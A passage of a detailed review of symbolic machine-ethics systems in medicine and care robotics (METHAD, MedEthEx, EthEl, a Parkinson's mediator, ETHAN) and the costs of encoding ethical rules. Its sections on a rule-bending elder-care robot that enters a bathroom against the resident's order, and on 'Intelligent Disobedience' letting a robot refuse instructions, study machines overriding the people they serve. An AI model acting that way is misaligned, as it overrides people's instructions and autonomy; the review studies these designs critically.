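| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The test figure of 75% is more informative than the training figure, because the algorithm had adjusted its weights to fit the training cases. With so few test cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 84% (95% confidence interval, treating the cases as independent). The results for individual categories are even less certain. For mental health, each version learned from two cases and was tested on one.

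The 75% would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of cases in which the recorded verdict favoured treatment, since a program that always recommended treatment would score that share. The added variants may also have made the test too easy. The team balanced the splits by type of case, but variants of the same case could still have ended up in both the training and the test sets.

Even a perfectly measured 75% might not be good enough for clinical use. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024), the bioethicist Craig Klugman asks what happens in the other 25% of cases and says that METHAD could solve only fairly simple cases. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the same cases as complex. A clinician can't tell from the output alone which cases are in the 25%. A value close to 0.5 signals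 doubt, but a value far from 0.5 can also be wrong, as happened with competent refusals before the correction.

### Objections and answers

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so two clinicians could describe the same patient differently and get different advice. Meier and colleagues accept that some inputs are open to interpretation and ask for great care in choosing the people who enter data. Their evaluation doesn't measure the problem, because the team itself entered the values for all 69 cases. A better test would be to give several clinicians the same patient's file and compare METHAD's recommendations.

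Coin and Dubljević also see a bias towards treatment. The first reason they give is that the scale has no neutral midpoint, since an output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval. This reason seems weak, because such an output would be rare on a continuous scale and the user sees the number, not just a yes or no. The early errors on refusals by competent patients are better evidence of such a bias, although the corrected version did best on refusals.

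They suspect that METHAD's emphasis on consequences is a second source of bias, because METHAD counts good and bad outcomes separately and leaves out fairness. Principlism separates these outcomes deliberately, however. Ross distinguished the duty to avoid harm from the duty to do good so that causing harm could weigh more than failing to do good. Leaving out fairness is harder to defend as a permanent choice, and the subtitle of *Automating Justice*, a commentary by Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), calls including it an ethical responsibility of computational bioethics.

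Coin and Dubljević propose an alternative, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which separately evaluates the person who acts, the act and its results. Each gets a score from −2 to +2, with 0 when the information is missing. The model predicts a positive moral judgement if all three are positive and a negative one if all three are negative. Their example is a rescue robot that has to decide whether to amputate the leg of a person trapped in a collapsed building and whether to keep searching for survivors. They want to test variations of such stories on different groups of people, in several languages and in virtual reality, before anyone builds the answers into a machine.

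Representing missing information with an explicit zero is useful. But Coin and Dubljević expect machines to apply the model at first only to unambiguous situations, in which all three scores point the same way. Clinicians are unlikely to need advice about those. The antibiotic case is difficult because a respectful act has a terrible consequence. The two teams also disagree about whose judgement should count. Meier and colleagues rely on ethics committees, whereas Coin and Dubljević first want broad agreement across cultures and stakeholder groups.

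Meier and colleagues replied to their critics later in 2022 in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* According to its abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the commentaries into criticisms of METHAD's development and the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems.

These programs also raise a problem that better training data would not solve. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* argues that their ethical guidance would need considerable authority to be useful, and that staff would then find it hard to resist a bad recommendation. Leaving clinicians free to ignore the advice reduces both the danger and the benefit. Meier and colleagues choose the safer option, foreseeing no unsupervised use and suggesting METHAD for training medical students or for informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee.

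### What became of the two systems

METHAD appears to have stopped at the proof of concept. Its funder, the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, lists it as a "Finished Project" (IEAI, *METHAD*, 2024). Meier and Hein presented it at a conference as the world's first algorithm to advise on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions (*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, 2023). The team had said that it would need hundreds more cases to make the recommendations robust, but in October 2025 the project's website still gave 69 cases and the same scores (Meier, Hein and colleagues, *METHAD*). None of these sources mentions a trial in a hospital.

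METHAD counts as a running program on the six-step scale. Unlike many prototypes, it has a user interface designed for patients as well as staff, but its published evaluation used cases from books. The next step would be a trial with users, and Meier and colleagues say that only larger clinical trials can show whether the 20 inputs are enough.

METHAD has been discussed much more than it has been tested. Its website lists 26 individual authors or groups who have commented on it. The systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* covers 44 publications, most of which refer either to METHAD or to an earlier proposal for predicting patients' preferences. Only one of the 44 was based on empirical research.

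Part of the reason is that the team never planned to take METHAD into hospitals. Meier said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* that the goal was not a product for clinical use that would replace human decisions, and the team concluded that machine intelligence was not yet good enough to risk using it to judge real patients' cases. He also said that questions such as who would be legally responsible for the advice had to be answered first. Counting METHAD as a failed product would be misleading, but its history also can't show whether a hospital would have bought a finished version.

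Other developers don't seem to have built similar systems. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, observes that automated decision support has affected clinical ethics less than other parts of medicine, though this doesn't settle whether clinicians want such advice. Some recent research has moved on to general-purpose language models. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) audited these models' recommendations on a set of cases.

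Like METHAD, MedEthEx got as far as a running program, and Meier and colleagues say that it never went beyond an early prototype. Its developers saw ethical advice as a first step towards machines that follow ethical principles themselves. A later version of their system added a second dilemma, about reminding patients to take their medication. A robot could act on this dilemma without waiting for a clinician to ask.

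## Care robots with explicit ethical rules

The Andersons called their next program EthEl, from "ethical eldercare". It decided when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal was serious enough to report to an overseer, such as a doctor or nurse. Unlike MedEthEx, which advised a professional who could ignore it, EthEl acted on its own decisions.

EthEl used the principle that MedEthEx had learned, but its scores changed with time. The overseer entered when the dose was due, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The overseer also entered the most benefit the dose could give and how many hours that benefit would take to be lost. The program then raised the scores for harm and lost benefit as the hours passed. Suppose, for example, that missing a dose would cause severe harm (a score of 2) after eight hours, and that the harm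 builds up steadily. The score would be 0.5 after two hours and 1.5 after six. At some point the principle would stop favouring the patient's refusal, and the robot would remind the patient again or notify the overseer.

This is one way to supply the fact `harm` in the earlier reminder rules. A doctor makes the medical judgement in advance, so the robot only needs a clock. But somebody has to make these estimates for every drug and every patient, and revise them when a prescription changes.

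The duties in MedEthEx and EthEl were fixed. The Andersons later built GenEth to help ethicists find principles for any domain. An ethicist describes a case, identifies its ethically relevant features and says which action is right. GenEth uses inductive logic programming to find a principle that fits, and searches again as the ethicist adds cases. The Andersons tested the principles by comparing the judgments that follow from them with ethicists' own judgments. Like the tests of MedEthEx and METHAD, this test measures agreement with experts about described cases and doesn't need a robot.

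### A robot that ranks all its actions by duty

The Andersons then worked with the roboticist Vincent Berenz on a robot that uses such a principle to choose everything it does. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, set out its control loop:

1. The robot's sensors and software produce ten perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time", "refused medication", "persistent immobility" and "ignored warning".
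2. From these, the program fills in a matrix that scores six possible actions on seven duties. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates it.
3. The principle compares the rows and picks out the ethically preferable action.
4. The robot performs that action, and the loop starts again.

The table below shows their example. It leaves out three duties on which every action scores 0: minimising harm, minimising non-interaction and preventing immobility. The last column shows what simple addition would give, and isn't part of the robot's reasoning.

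| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The principle selects "remind", presumably because a dose is due and the robot has a commitment to mention it. If each action's scores were simply added up, reminding, charging and seeking a task would tie. Charging scores two points higher than reminding on readiness, and seeking a task scores two points higher on doing good, but under the principle, reminding's two-point lead on commitments outweighs either advantage in this situation.

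The robot needs a stronger reason to notify a carer than to warn the patient, because notifying lowers the autonomy score by two points and warning lowers it by one. If the patient ignored a warning and the missed dose became dangerous, the harm column would no longer be all zeros, and "notify" could move to the top.

In this design the ethical principle governs all of the robot's behaviour, whereas an ethical governor is added to a machine that already has its own way of choosing actions. Even recharging is an ethical choice here, because a robot with a flat battery can't keep its commitments. This design takes more work to encode. Each new action needs a method for scoring it on all seven duties, and each new duty needs scores for all six actions. The robot's perceptions are also yes-or-no facts, so unclear refusals are a problem here too, as in the reminder example.

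Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that they implemented the method on a simulated and a real robot. Their earlier diagram of the control loop includes NAOqi, the software that runs the small humanoid robot Nao. Nallur's survey lists a user study for the eldercare robot but does not identify the participants. The evidence therefore supports a working laboratory robot but does not establish whether elderly people ever used it.

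### A mediator for Parkinson's patients and their carers

Parkinson's disease can weaken the facial muscles until a patient's face looks blank, a symptom called facial masking. Carers may then misread what the patient feels, which harms the relationship. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin propose a robot that stays with the patient and carer and steps in when either one's dignity is at risk.

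They adapted the governor that Arkin's group had designed for autonomous weapons. The military version had one possible output, which was permission to fire. The new version watches people instead of checking the robot's own plans, and it has to choose something to say or do. It applies four prohibitions and two obligations:

| Rule | What triggers an intervention | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
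| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its own average, measured in the first few minutes | Asks if the patient is upset or suggests calming down |
| No foul language | Speech recognition counts too many offensive words | Same |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the carer, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | Same |
| No withdrawal | The patient is silent or very quiet for too long | Asks if the patient feels bad, asks for an answer or tells a joke |
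| Stay until the session ends | A pressure sensor detects nobody in the patient's seat for too long | Asks the patient to come back |
| Keep both people safe | The situation matches a risk on the patient's list | Says that it isn't safe and asks them to stop |

The logic is simple. Software turns sound, video and seat pressure into twelve true-or-false statements, and each rule combines two of them. The interrupting rule, in the earlier notation, would be

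`intervene ← overlap, not backchannel`

where `backchannel` covers the "uh-huh" remarks. If several rules apply at once, safety comes first. The robot speaks one line at a time but can combine gestures from different responses, and if the same problem continues after an intervention, it stops using that one.

Most of the work is in setting the thresholds, which Shim and Arkin planned to do by experiment. They chose these six rules partly because a robot can detect violations systematically. They left out subtler signals, such as a slight change of nuance in a sentence, until the technology improves.

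The rules come from clinical manuals, some of which are not about Parkinson's disease. One of the main sources for the anger rules is a guide to outpatient treatment for substance abuse. Staff following it name the inappropriate behaviour, say that it is not allowed and explain the consequences. An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and objected that the interventions should not blame patients. The expert also asked for the rules to make more use of each patient's diagnosis and history, and to put safety first. Shim and Arkin changed the rules and responses accordingly, which corrected a real mistake, but they relied on one person's opinion.

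The revised rules still fit the project's purpose poorly in some ways. The project began with a concern that carers misjudge patients, yet only the patient can trigger five of the six rules. If a carer shouted or interrupted, the robot would not step in unless the situation matched a listed risk. Parkinson's disease also often softens the voice, so a robot following the withdrawal rule could mistake a symptom for reluctance, the kind of misreading it is supposed to prevent. The rule about staying treats leaving as a violation, although a competent adult is normally free to end a therapy session. The robot only asks the patient to return, which limits the harm.

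Shim and Arkin planned to show videos of the robot to focus groups of Parkinson's patients and carers, and later to evaluate it in a clinic. The project page *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes the evaluation that Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati published in 2017. They put the governor on a humanoid robot and recorded it in staged situations that called for different interventions. They then showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate. The page describes them as the target population but does not mention that any of them had Parkinson's disease or cared for someone who did. It gives neither the number of participants nor any ratings, and reports only that the team used the interviews to evaluate the governor and improve its rules for further trials.

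The governor is one of three systems for which Nallur recorded a user study. Participants in that study judged videos, so the governor was tested on a laboratory robot but not in a trial with users. Watching a robot interrupt an actor is quite different from being interrupted by one during a difficult conversation, and the interviews could miss the embarrassment that an intervention might cause.

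In related research at Tufts University, which collaborated on the project, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen asked people with Parkinson's disease for their opinions after they had discussed their health with a robot and with a human. This preliminary study explored whether patients would accept robots in their treatment. The mediator itself was still only planned.

### When a robot may break a rule

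A robot that always obeys its rules can leave someone in danger. In his survey, Nallur calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal with all situations, including ones its designer did not anticipate. He expects rules fixed in advance to have trouble with new situations. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur try to solve this problem with an idea from research on organisations, where people sometimes break a rule to help others.

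Their test case is the bathroom dilemma. A robot follows an elderly resident who lives alone and records the resident's daily activities so that others can spot cognitive problems. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. Visits usually take ten minutes, with a standard deviation of five, but this time the resident does not come out. The robot can wait outside, go in or go to its charging station.

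The robot follows three rules. It may not enter a room that the resident has put off limits until the resident lifts the ban, it must move away when told to, and it may not recharge while its battery is above 25%. One module checks each possible action against these rules, and another scores it on autonomy, wellbeing and availability (whether the robot has enough power to keep working). Disobeying an instruction, for instance, scores −0.7 on autonomy, and physically restraining the resident scores −1. The wellbeing score for waiting falls over time and drops below zero after 15 minutes, which is the average length of a visit plus one standard deviation.

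The robot also has a store of cases with expert opinions. Each case records the circumstances, the scores, an action, the intention behind it and whether an expert finds the action acceptable. When the robot considers an action, the program finds the three most similar cases and takes a weighted vote. Each case's vote is worth 1 divided by its distance from the present situation, up to a maximum of 5. Suppose experts found going in acceptable in the closest case, at a distance of 0.1, but unacceptable in the other two, at 0.25 and 0.5. Approval gets 5 votes and disapproval gets 4 + 2 = 6, so the program advises against going in.

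A final module weighs this advice against the robot's "character", a set of priorities from 1 to 10 that the people responsible for the robot can choose. In the experiment, wellbeing had a priority of 9, and autonomy and availability each had 3. If the experts' cases and these priorities both support an action, the robot may take it even though a rule forbids it.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with a robot that only follows the rules and a utilitarian robot that combines the three scores. All three were simulated on a 13-by-13 grid. The times below are measured from the start of each run and include the walk to the bathroom.

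| Situation | Rules only | Utilitarian | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten-minute visit | stays out | stays out | stays out |
| Resident never comes out | stays out | enters after 2 hours 15 minutes | enters after 22 minutes |
| Resident takes 20 minutes but is fine | stays out | stays out | enters after 22 minutes |
| Battery very low | leaves to charge after 13 minutes | leaves at once, then alternates between charging and checking | leaves after 13 minutes, then checks on the resident |
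| Past injuries in the bathroom | stays out | enters after 41 minutes | enters after 12 minutes |

The second case is the best argument for bending rules, since the resident may have collapsed and neither of the other robots reacts in a reasonable time. In the third, the robot walks in on someone who only needed more time, and Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that it violated the resident's autonomy needlessly. They attribute this to the robot being unable to see through the door. A human carer couldn't either, but could knock or call out before going in. The simulated robot could do neither, so the dilemma is harsher than it would be in most homes.

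The case with past injuries is harder to interpret. Ramanayake and Nallur count it as a success because the robot took the resident's history into account. They also list the visit as an ordinary ten-minute one, which would mean the robot again intruded on someone who was fine. But the visit may have been longer, because the utilitarian robot entered after 41 minutes, long after a ten-minute visit would have ended.

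According to the paper's abstract, rule bending upholds values such as autonomy better without sacrificing beneficence. The results support the claim about beneficence more than the claim about autonomy. The rule-bending robot entered the bathroom against instructions in three of the five cases, the utilitarian robot in two and the rule-following robot in none. Entering let the rule-bending robot check earlier on a resident who might be in trouble, as one would expect from a robot that gives wellbeing three times the priority of autonomy.

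The comparison is also somewhat unfair to rules. A programmer who had thought of long visits could have written

`stay_out ← told, not overdue`

with `overdue` true after 15 minutes, and the rule-following robot would then have entered in the second and third cases too. Ramanayake and Nallur left such gaps on purpose, because real rule sets have them. But an experienced elder-care practitioner had validated the cases in the store, so this was not a situation that nobody had foreseen. A better test would use situations that neither the programmers nor the practitioner had considered. The program would still find the three nearest cases, however poor the match.

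Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, suggest a related approach for a care-home robot. Under their framework, Intelligent Disobedience, the robot deliberates about decisions that may have ethical consequences and can refuse an instruction. They define the framework formally for the care home and list what an implementation would require, so it is a formal model, the first step of the scale.

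### The systems compared

The maturity column uses the six-step scale.

| System | Norms | Source of norms | Testing | Participants | Maturity | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthEl | three medical duties whose scores change over time | principle learned by MedEthEx | example cases | none known | running program | led to the later robot |
| GenEth | principles for a chosen domain | cases judged by ethicists | comparison with ethicists' verdicts | ethicists | running program | tool for finding principles |
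| Value-driven eldercare robot | seven duties and a learned principle | cases judged by ethicists | simulation and a real robot | user study, participants not known | laboratory robot | published in 2018 |
| Parkinson's governor | four prohibitions, two obligations | clinical manuals, one expert's review | interviews about recorded videos | people aged 60 or older | laboratory robot | further trials intended in 2017 |
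| Rule-bending robot | three rules, with exceptions based on cases | programmers, expert opinions | five simulated cases | none; one practitioner validated the cases | simulation | research code online |
| Intelligent Disobedience | conditions for refusing an instruction | formal framework | none reported | none | formal model | proposal from 2023 |

None of these systems clearly reached a trial with users, let alone routine use. The two that ran on physical robots only had to recognise a short list of situations: ten perceptions for the eldercare robot and six kinds of rule violation for the Parkinson's governor. The projects in the table also don't get steadily closer to use over time, since the two most recent are a simulation and a proposal. These two address a different, harder problem than the older robots did, which may explain this better than slower progress does.

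### Care robots in 2025 and 2026

Ramanayake and Nallur note that many elder-care robots are already on the market, but none of the recent work discussed here describes a product that reasons from explicit ethical norms. This is only moderate evidence that no such product exists, because manufacturers seldom publish their control software.

Recent projects consider ethics mostly at the design stage. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed concerns about robots in health care, education and private homes, and asked two focus groups of technology ethicists to validate a list of topics and values. They built the results into a web tool, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass. It provides advice for robot makers, and a robot designed with it need not represent any of the values in its program.

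ElliQ, a companion robot for older people who live alone, is a commercial example of a similar approach. Its developers wrote down guiding principles that reflect their decisions about the robot's character and behaviour. The principles might, for example, lead a designer to make the robot less insistent. A robot designed this way would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms, unless its program also used the principles to choose what to do.

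Human oversight is the other common answer. A commentary in Bioethics Today, *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, says human partners must constantly evaluate a care robot to protect patients' data and keep the robot in line with the values of the people it affects. It also calls for transparent "ethical guidance functions", partly because people can't follow the reasoning of an opaque AI system. Explicit rules would be one way to provide these functions, which the recommendation suggests are not yet standard.

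Care-robot makers probably rely on design choices, fixed limits and human supervision, though there is little evidence that they use fixed limits. Such limits could still replace some of the decisions EthEl was meant to make. For example, a pill dispenser could alert a relative after two missed doses, which would settle in advance when the risk to the patient outweighs the patient's privacy.

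## The view that encoding costs too much and the result is brittle

One explanation for the scarcity of symbolic ethical AI is that encoding takes more work than most projects can spare, and that the finished system still fails in situations its designers did not foresee. EthEl, for example, took far more encoding than a pill dispenser with a fixed limit, because it needed separate estimates for every drug and every patient.

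Engineers in the field make this case themselves. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* argues that machine ethics would remain a hard area of AI even if philosophers settled all their disagreements. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, which they describe in *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems* as proofs of concept with very limited ethics, "far from practical application". Researchers seldom measure the encoding labour in hours or money, so the evidence of how much work encoding takes comes mostly from what individual projects had to do by hand.

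### Writing down norms and background facts

People use common sense when they make ethical decisions, whereas a symbolic system has only what somebody has coded in its formal language. Charisi and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. A machine needs a rule for this, though no human does, and it isn't obvious which other judgements of this kind would have to be coded.

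Most of the labour in HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") goes into building a causal model, a graph of actions and their consequences with arrows from causes to effects. HERA's developers write ethical principles as logical formulas, and several ethical theories can use the same graph, so adding a second theory takes little extra work. But Nallur points out that a person has to build the causal model in advance, and that the agent can't revise it when it meets new information or a new environment.

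Even a tiny causal model can go wrong. In the slides for *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) describes a smart home from joint work with Felix Lindner, one of HERA's developers, and others. In the notation of the reminder rules, its causal model is roughly

`can_see ← lights_on`
`can_see ← daylight`
`leave_house ← evacuation_attempt, can_see`
`safe ← leave_house`
`safe ← not danger`
`danger ← fire`

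Each result also has a value: +10 if people are safe, −1 if they leave the house, −1 if the lights are on, and either 0 or +2 if people can see, depending on the context. Suppose a fire breaks out at night. Turning on the lights and starting an evacuation would score at least 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so a program that added up the values would do both. But this home follows the principle of double effect, which permits an action only if its consequences are good on balance and none of the bad ones is intended. Leaving the house has a negative value, and it is also how people become safe. The program presumably treats it as an intended bad result, so the home doesn't evacuate anyone.

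Each entry in this model is reasonable by itself, since having to leave home is a nuisance on most days. The error could easily be fixed by making the value of leaving depend on whether there is a fire, but somebody has to find it first, and reading through the list is unlikely to reveal it. Dennis notes that stakeholders could in theory approve such a list. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) do not believe that asking stakeholders for their values guarantees a correct system.

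Work on aircraft needed different specialists. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues present an early version of ETHAN, the program that ranks emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. They derived three scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. For each scenario, they chose and ranked the ethical concerns, then hard-coded the possible plans and the concerns each might violate. They did not build a general planner, so adding a fourth scenario would have meant repeating much of this work.

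### Turning sensor readings into terms

Encoders also have to connect words such as "distress" and "refusal" to something a machine can detect. *Practical Challenges* finds that the case studies of implemented systems either use very simple methods or rely on an "oracle" that gives the ethical reasoner the right facts. Arkin's group, for example, called it a major assumption that a military robot could identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war", and supplied the relevant information in each test scenario.

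A single detector can't identify every ethical feature. A simulation can predict that a person will walk into a hole, but it can't establish whether an action threatens that person's free will. *Practical Challenges* therefore proposes a separate evidence module for each feature, such as safety, privacy or autonomy, and a central program that weighs their reports. Some modules would have to ask questions. For example, a home robot might need to check that its owner understands the dangers of smoking before letting the owner smoke. Under this design, every feature that an ethicist wants to include adds work.

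The same observation can also mean different things in different settings. Winfield and colleagues note, for example, that a frail elderly person is at greater risk than a fit one, and that a nurse's presence changes the situation for a care robot. They think risk and context are hard to perceive accurately even in a controlled environment.

Small perception errors also add up. If each of the eldercare robot's ten perceptions were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Many of the mistakes would not change the robot's action, but even a perfect ethical principle could not correct those that did.

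This is a strong argument about robots, but it applies to learned systems as well as symbolic ones, since both have to perceive that somebody is in danger. However, developers can sometimes train a learned system directly on recordings, while a symbolic system needs a term with a fixed meaning to connect the microphone's input to the rule.

### Conflicts, gaps and typing errors

Selmer Bringsjord's group built early ethical governors in formal logic in 2006. According to Nallur, the governors had problems with speed, and even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee how the system would behave. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If one rule requires a robot to stay with a patient and another requires it to leave, a theorem prover can derive that the robot must do both, and that it must also do something unrelated, such as set off the fire alarm.

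The group later demonstrated a robot that guards a prisoner of war and has to choose between retaliating against an attack and holding back. Engineers can formally verify its logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. But the group tested only a few scenarios in a laboratory, and a designer still has to decide in advance which rules to include.

Ranking the rules can settle conflicts between them, but it makes the system fragile in another way. Vanderelst and Winfield gave humanoid Nao robots a version of Asimov's three laws. An ordinary controller turned a goal such as "deliver package" into tasks and then into movements. Above it, a consequence engine predicted the results of the current plan every few seconds and penalized any breach of the laws, most heavily for the first (do not harm people or let them come to harm), less for the second (obey orders) and least for the third (protect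 yourself). When the engine predicted a breach, it could interrupt the controller and set new goals.

Suppose, for illustration, that the penalties are −100, −10 and −1. Somebody orders the robot to stay where it is while another person walks towards a hole. Staying carries a penalty of −100 and intervening a penalty of −10, so the robot intervenes. If a programmer typed −1000 instead of −10, the program would still run, but the robot would obey the order and let the person fall. Nallur calls the robots' ethics "extremely fragile" because one typing error in valid code could completely reverse their priorities.

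A ranking avoids some of this delicate balancing of numbers. *Practical Challenges* describes how Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, replaced the numerical scores in an earlier consequence engine with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome is and whether a human or a robot suffers it. But a programmer can also mistakenly enter a ranking in reverse order, and the early paper on ETHAN appears to contain an example.

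In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Concerns that are worse to violate have a higher rank, and the program first compares the worst violation in each plan.

| Plan | What it risks | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the printed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, a member of staff | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
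| Continue | an aircraft with people on board | 4 | 1 |

The ranks in the text make the program turn left, but those in the printed code would make it drive straight at the other aircraft. The printed ranks are probably a misprint, because Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, and their code for a second scenario has the ranks in the right direction. Still, a computer would accept either version without reporting an error.

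Formal verification can catch a reversed ranking if engineers write the property to be checked separately from the ranking. If they generated the property from the reversed ranking, the program would pass despite the error. Verification also wouldn't help with the smart home, where the program could follow its specification exactly and still leave people in a fire.

Even a correct ranking leaves some situations uncovered. The early version of ETHAN assumes that its designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If the ranking for landing puts people above animals, and the ranking for low fuel puts power lines above animals, an aircraft landing with low fuel has no ranking between people and power lines. Dennis and colleagues recognise the general problem and leave overlapping and unknown contexts to future work.

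The ranking also doesn't reflect how serious a violation is. In the low-fuel scenario, the aircraft can land in a field with people, in a field with power lines or on an empty public road. It chooses the road, which seems sensible. But because "do not collide with people" has the highest rank, a field with one person at its far edge would be rated as bad as a crowded one. The encoder doesn't have to estimate probabilities and degrees of harm, but the aircraft makes poor decisions when those matter.

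### How much computation the rules need

Charisi and colleagues point out that in symbolic AI, the more a formal language can express, the more computation it takes to reason in it. Storing many statements is easy, but working out what follows from them and whether they are consistent is hard. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Solvers can skip most of these in many practical problems, but no known method is fast for every set of rules. Logics that can also express "every patient" or "some drug" are harder still, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

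Model checkers have a similar problem, and *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) advises engineers to choose the model and the properties carefully to keep the number of states manageable.

The work on ETHAN indicates how long verification can take. In the early paper, Dennis and colleagues checked a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and any evasive plan might succeed or fail. The model had 54 states, and each property took between 21 and 25 seconds to check on a desktop computer. They left open how well the method would scale. Nallur's figure of four days for four properties refers to the fuller study, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). If both figures are right, each property took several thousand times as long to check as in the early paper.

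The later work also covered many more possibilities, which probably explains much of the difference. Dennis describes one check in which the plans had no fixed content and the model checker tried every combination of violated concerns. With four concerns, each plan has 16 possible combinations, so three plans together have 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096. With eight concerns, three plans have about 16.8 million.

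Four days of computing is inconvenient if every change to the rules requires another check. But the check runs before release, and an aircraft manufacturer could easily fit it into its schedule. Charisi and colleagues themselves note that model checking scales within reasonable limits and that industry uses it widely.

Time matters more while a robot is running. The first consequence engine, on small e-puck robots, simulated all the possible actions on a simplified map. The later one, on Nao robots, examined only a limited set of options for practical reasons. The ordinary controller supplied these options, so part of the ethical choice took place before the consequence engine ran. If the options didn't include stepping between a person and a hole, the engine couldn't select that action.

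Computation seems the weakest part of the argument that encoding takes too many resources. A system that advises an ethics committee can take minutes to answer, and MedEthEx's rule is so short that a person can apply it by hand. Learned systems also have computational limits. Nallur mentions that finding the best behaviour can be infeasible for an agent that only partly observes its surroundings, which is also a problem for reinforcement learning.

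### What a general rule saves and leaves untested

The number of cases that a rule has to cover can grow very quickly. MedEthEx's three duties already allow 729 profiles, or combinations of differences between two actions, because scores from −2 to +2 give nine possible differences on each duty (from −4 to +4). With seven duties, the number of profiles is

`9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 4,782,969`

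Swapping the two actions only reverses the signs, so the ethicist needs to judge about half of the profiles. At one profile a minute, the ethicist would need about six hours for three duties and about 20 years of full-time work for seven.

A general rule avoids most of this work. From the antibiotic case, MedEthEx learned a condition that requires a lead of at least 3 on autonomy. This condition covers 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 of the 729 profiles, so a single verdict settled more than a fifth of them. With seven duties, it would cover over a million. *Practical Challenges* reports that the eldercare robot's learned principle divides the possible differences into 13 regions, which average nearly 368,000 profiles each on the scale used here.

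This saving makes more testing necessary. Only nine of the 162 profiles can occur in the refusal dilemma, and the published evaluation of MedEthEx gives no information about the other 153. With seven duties, spot checks could easily miss a serious mistake. A rule that was wrong on one profile in a thousand would be wrong on nearly 4,800 profiles in total, but a team that tested 1,000 random profiles would have a 37% chance of finding no error.

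However, these totals make the task look harder than it is, because a robot can't meet most of the profiles. The eldercare robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, so it can distinguish at most 1,024 (2^10) situations. An ethicist who spent a minute reviewing the robot's choice in each one would finish in about 17 hours, and no combination of those ten facts could then lead to an unexpected choice.

Facts outside the list could still cause errors. Suppose a patient refuses her pills because the pharmacy delivered the wrong ones. The robot perceives only that she has refused her medication, so it might keep reminding her and finally report her to a nurse. Testing all 1,024 situations would not reveal this problem. For a small system, then, brittleness comes mostly from missing terms, which extra computing power can't supply.

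### Ways to make encoding cheaper

The most obvious remedy is to limit each system to a narrow domain. Nallur suggests domain-specific ethics as a step toward more general ethical machines, and Charisi and colleagues want moral philosophers to work out the minimum that a given class of machines needs. Developers can test a system completely when it uses only a short list of facts, as with the eldercare robot. But each new domain needs new encoding, so a developer can't spread the cost over many customers as easily.

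A narrow domain can also make the ethical reasoning redundant. Once an ethicist has approved the robot's choice in all 1,024 situations, its makers could store the choices in a table and leave out the duties and the principle. The robot would behave the same way, but in Moor's terms it would be an implicit ethical agent. If developers often do this, making ethics easier to encode by narrowing the domain will not always lead to the use of symbolic ethical AI.

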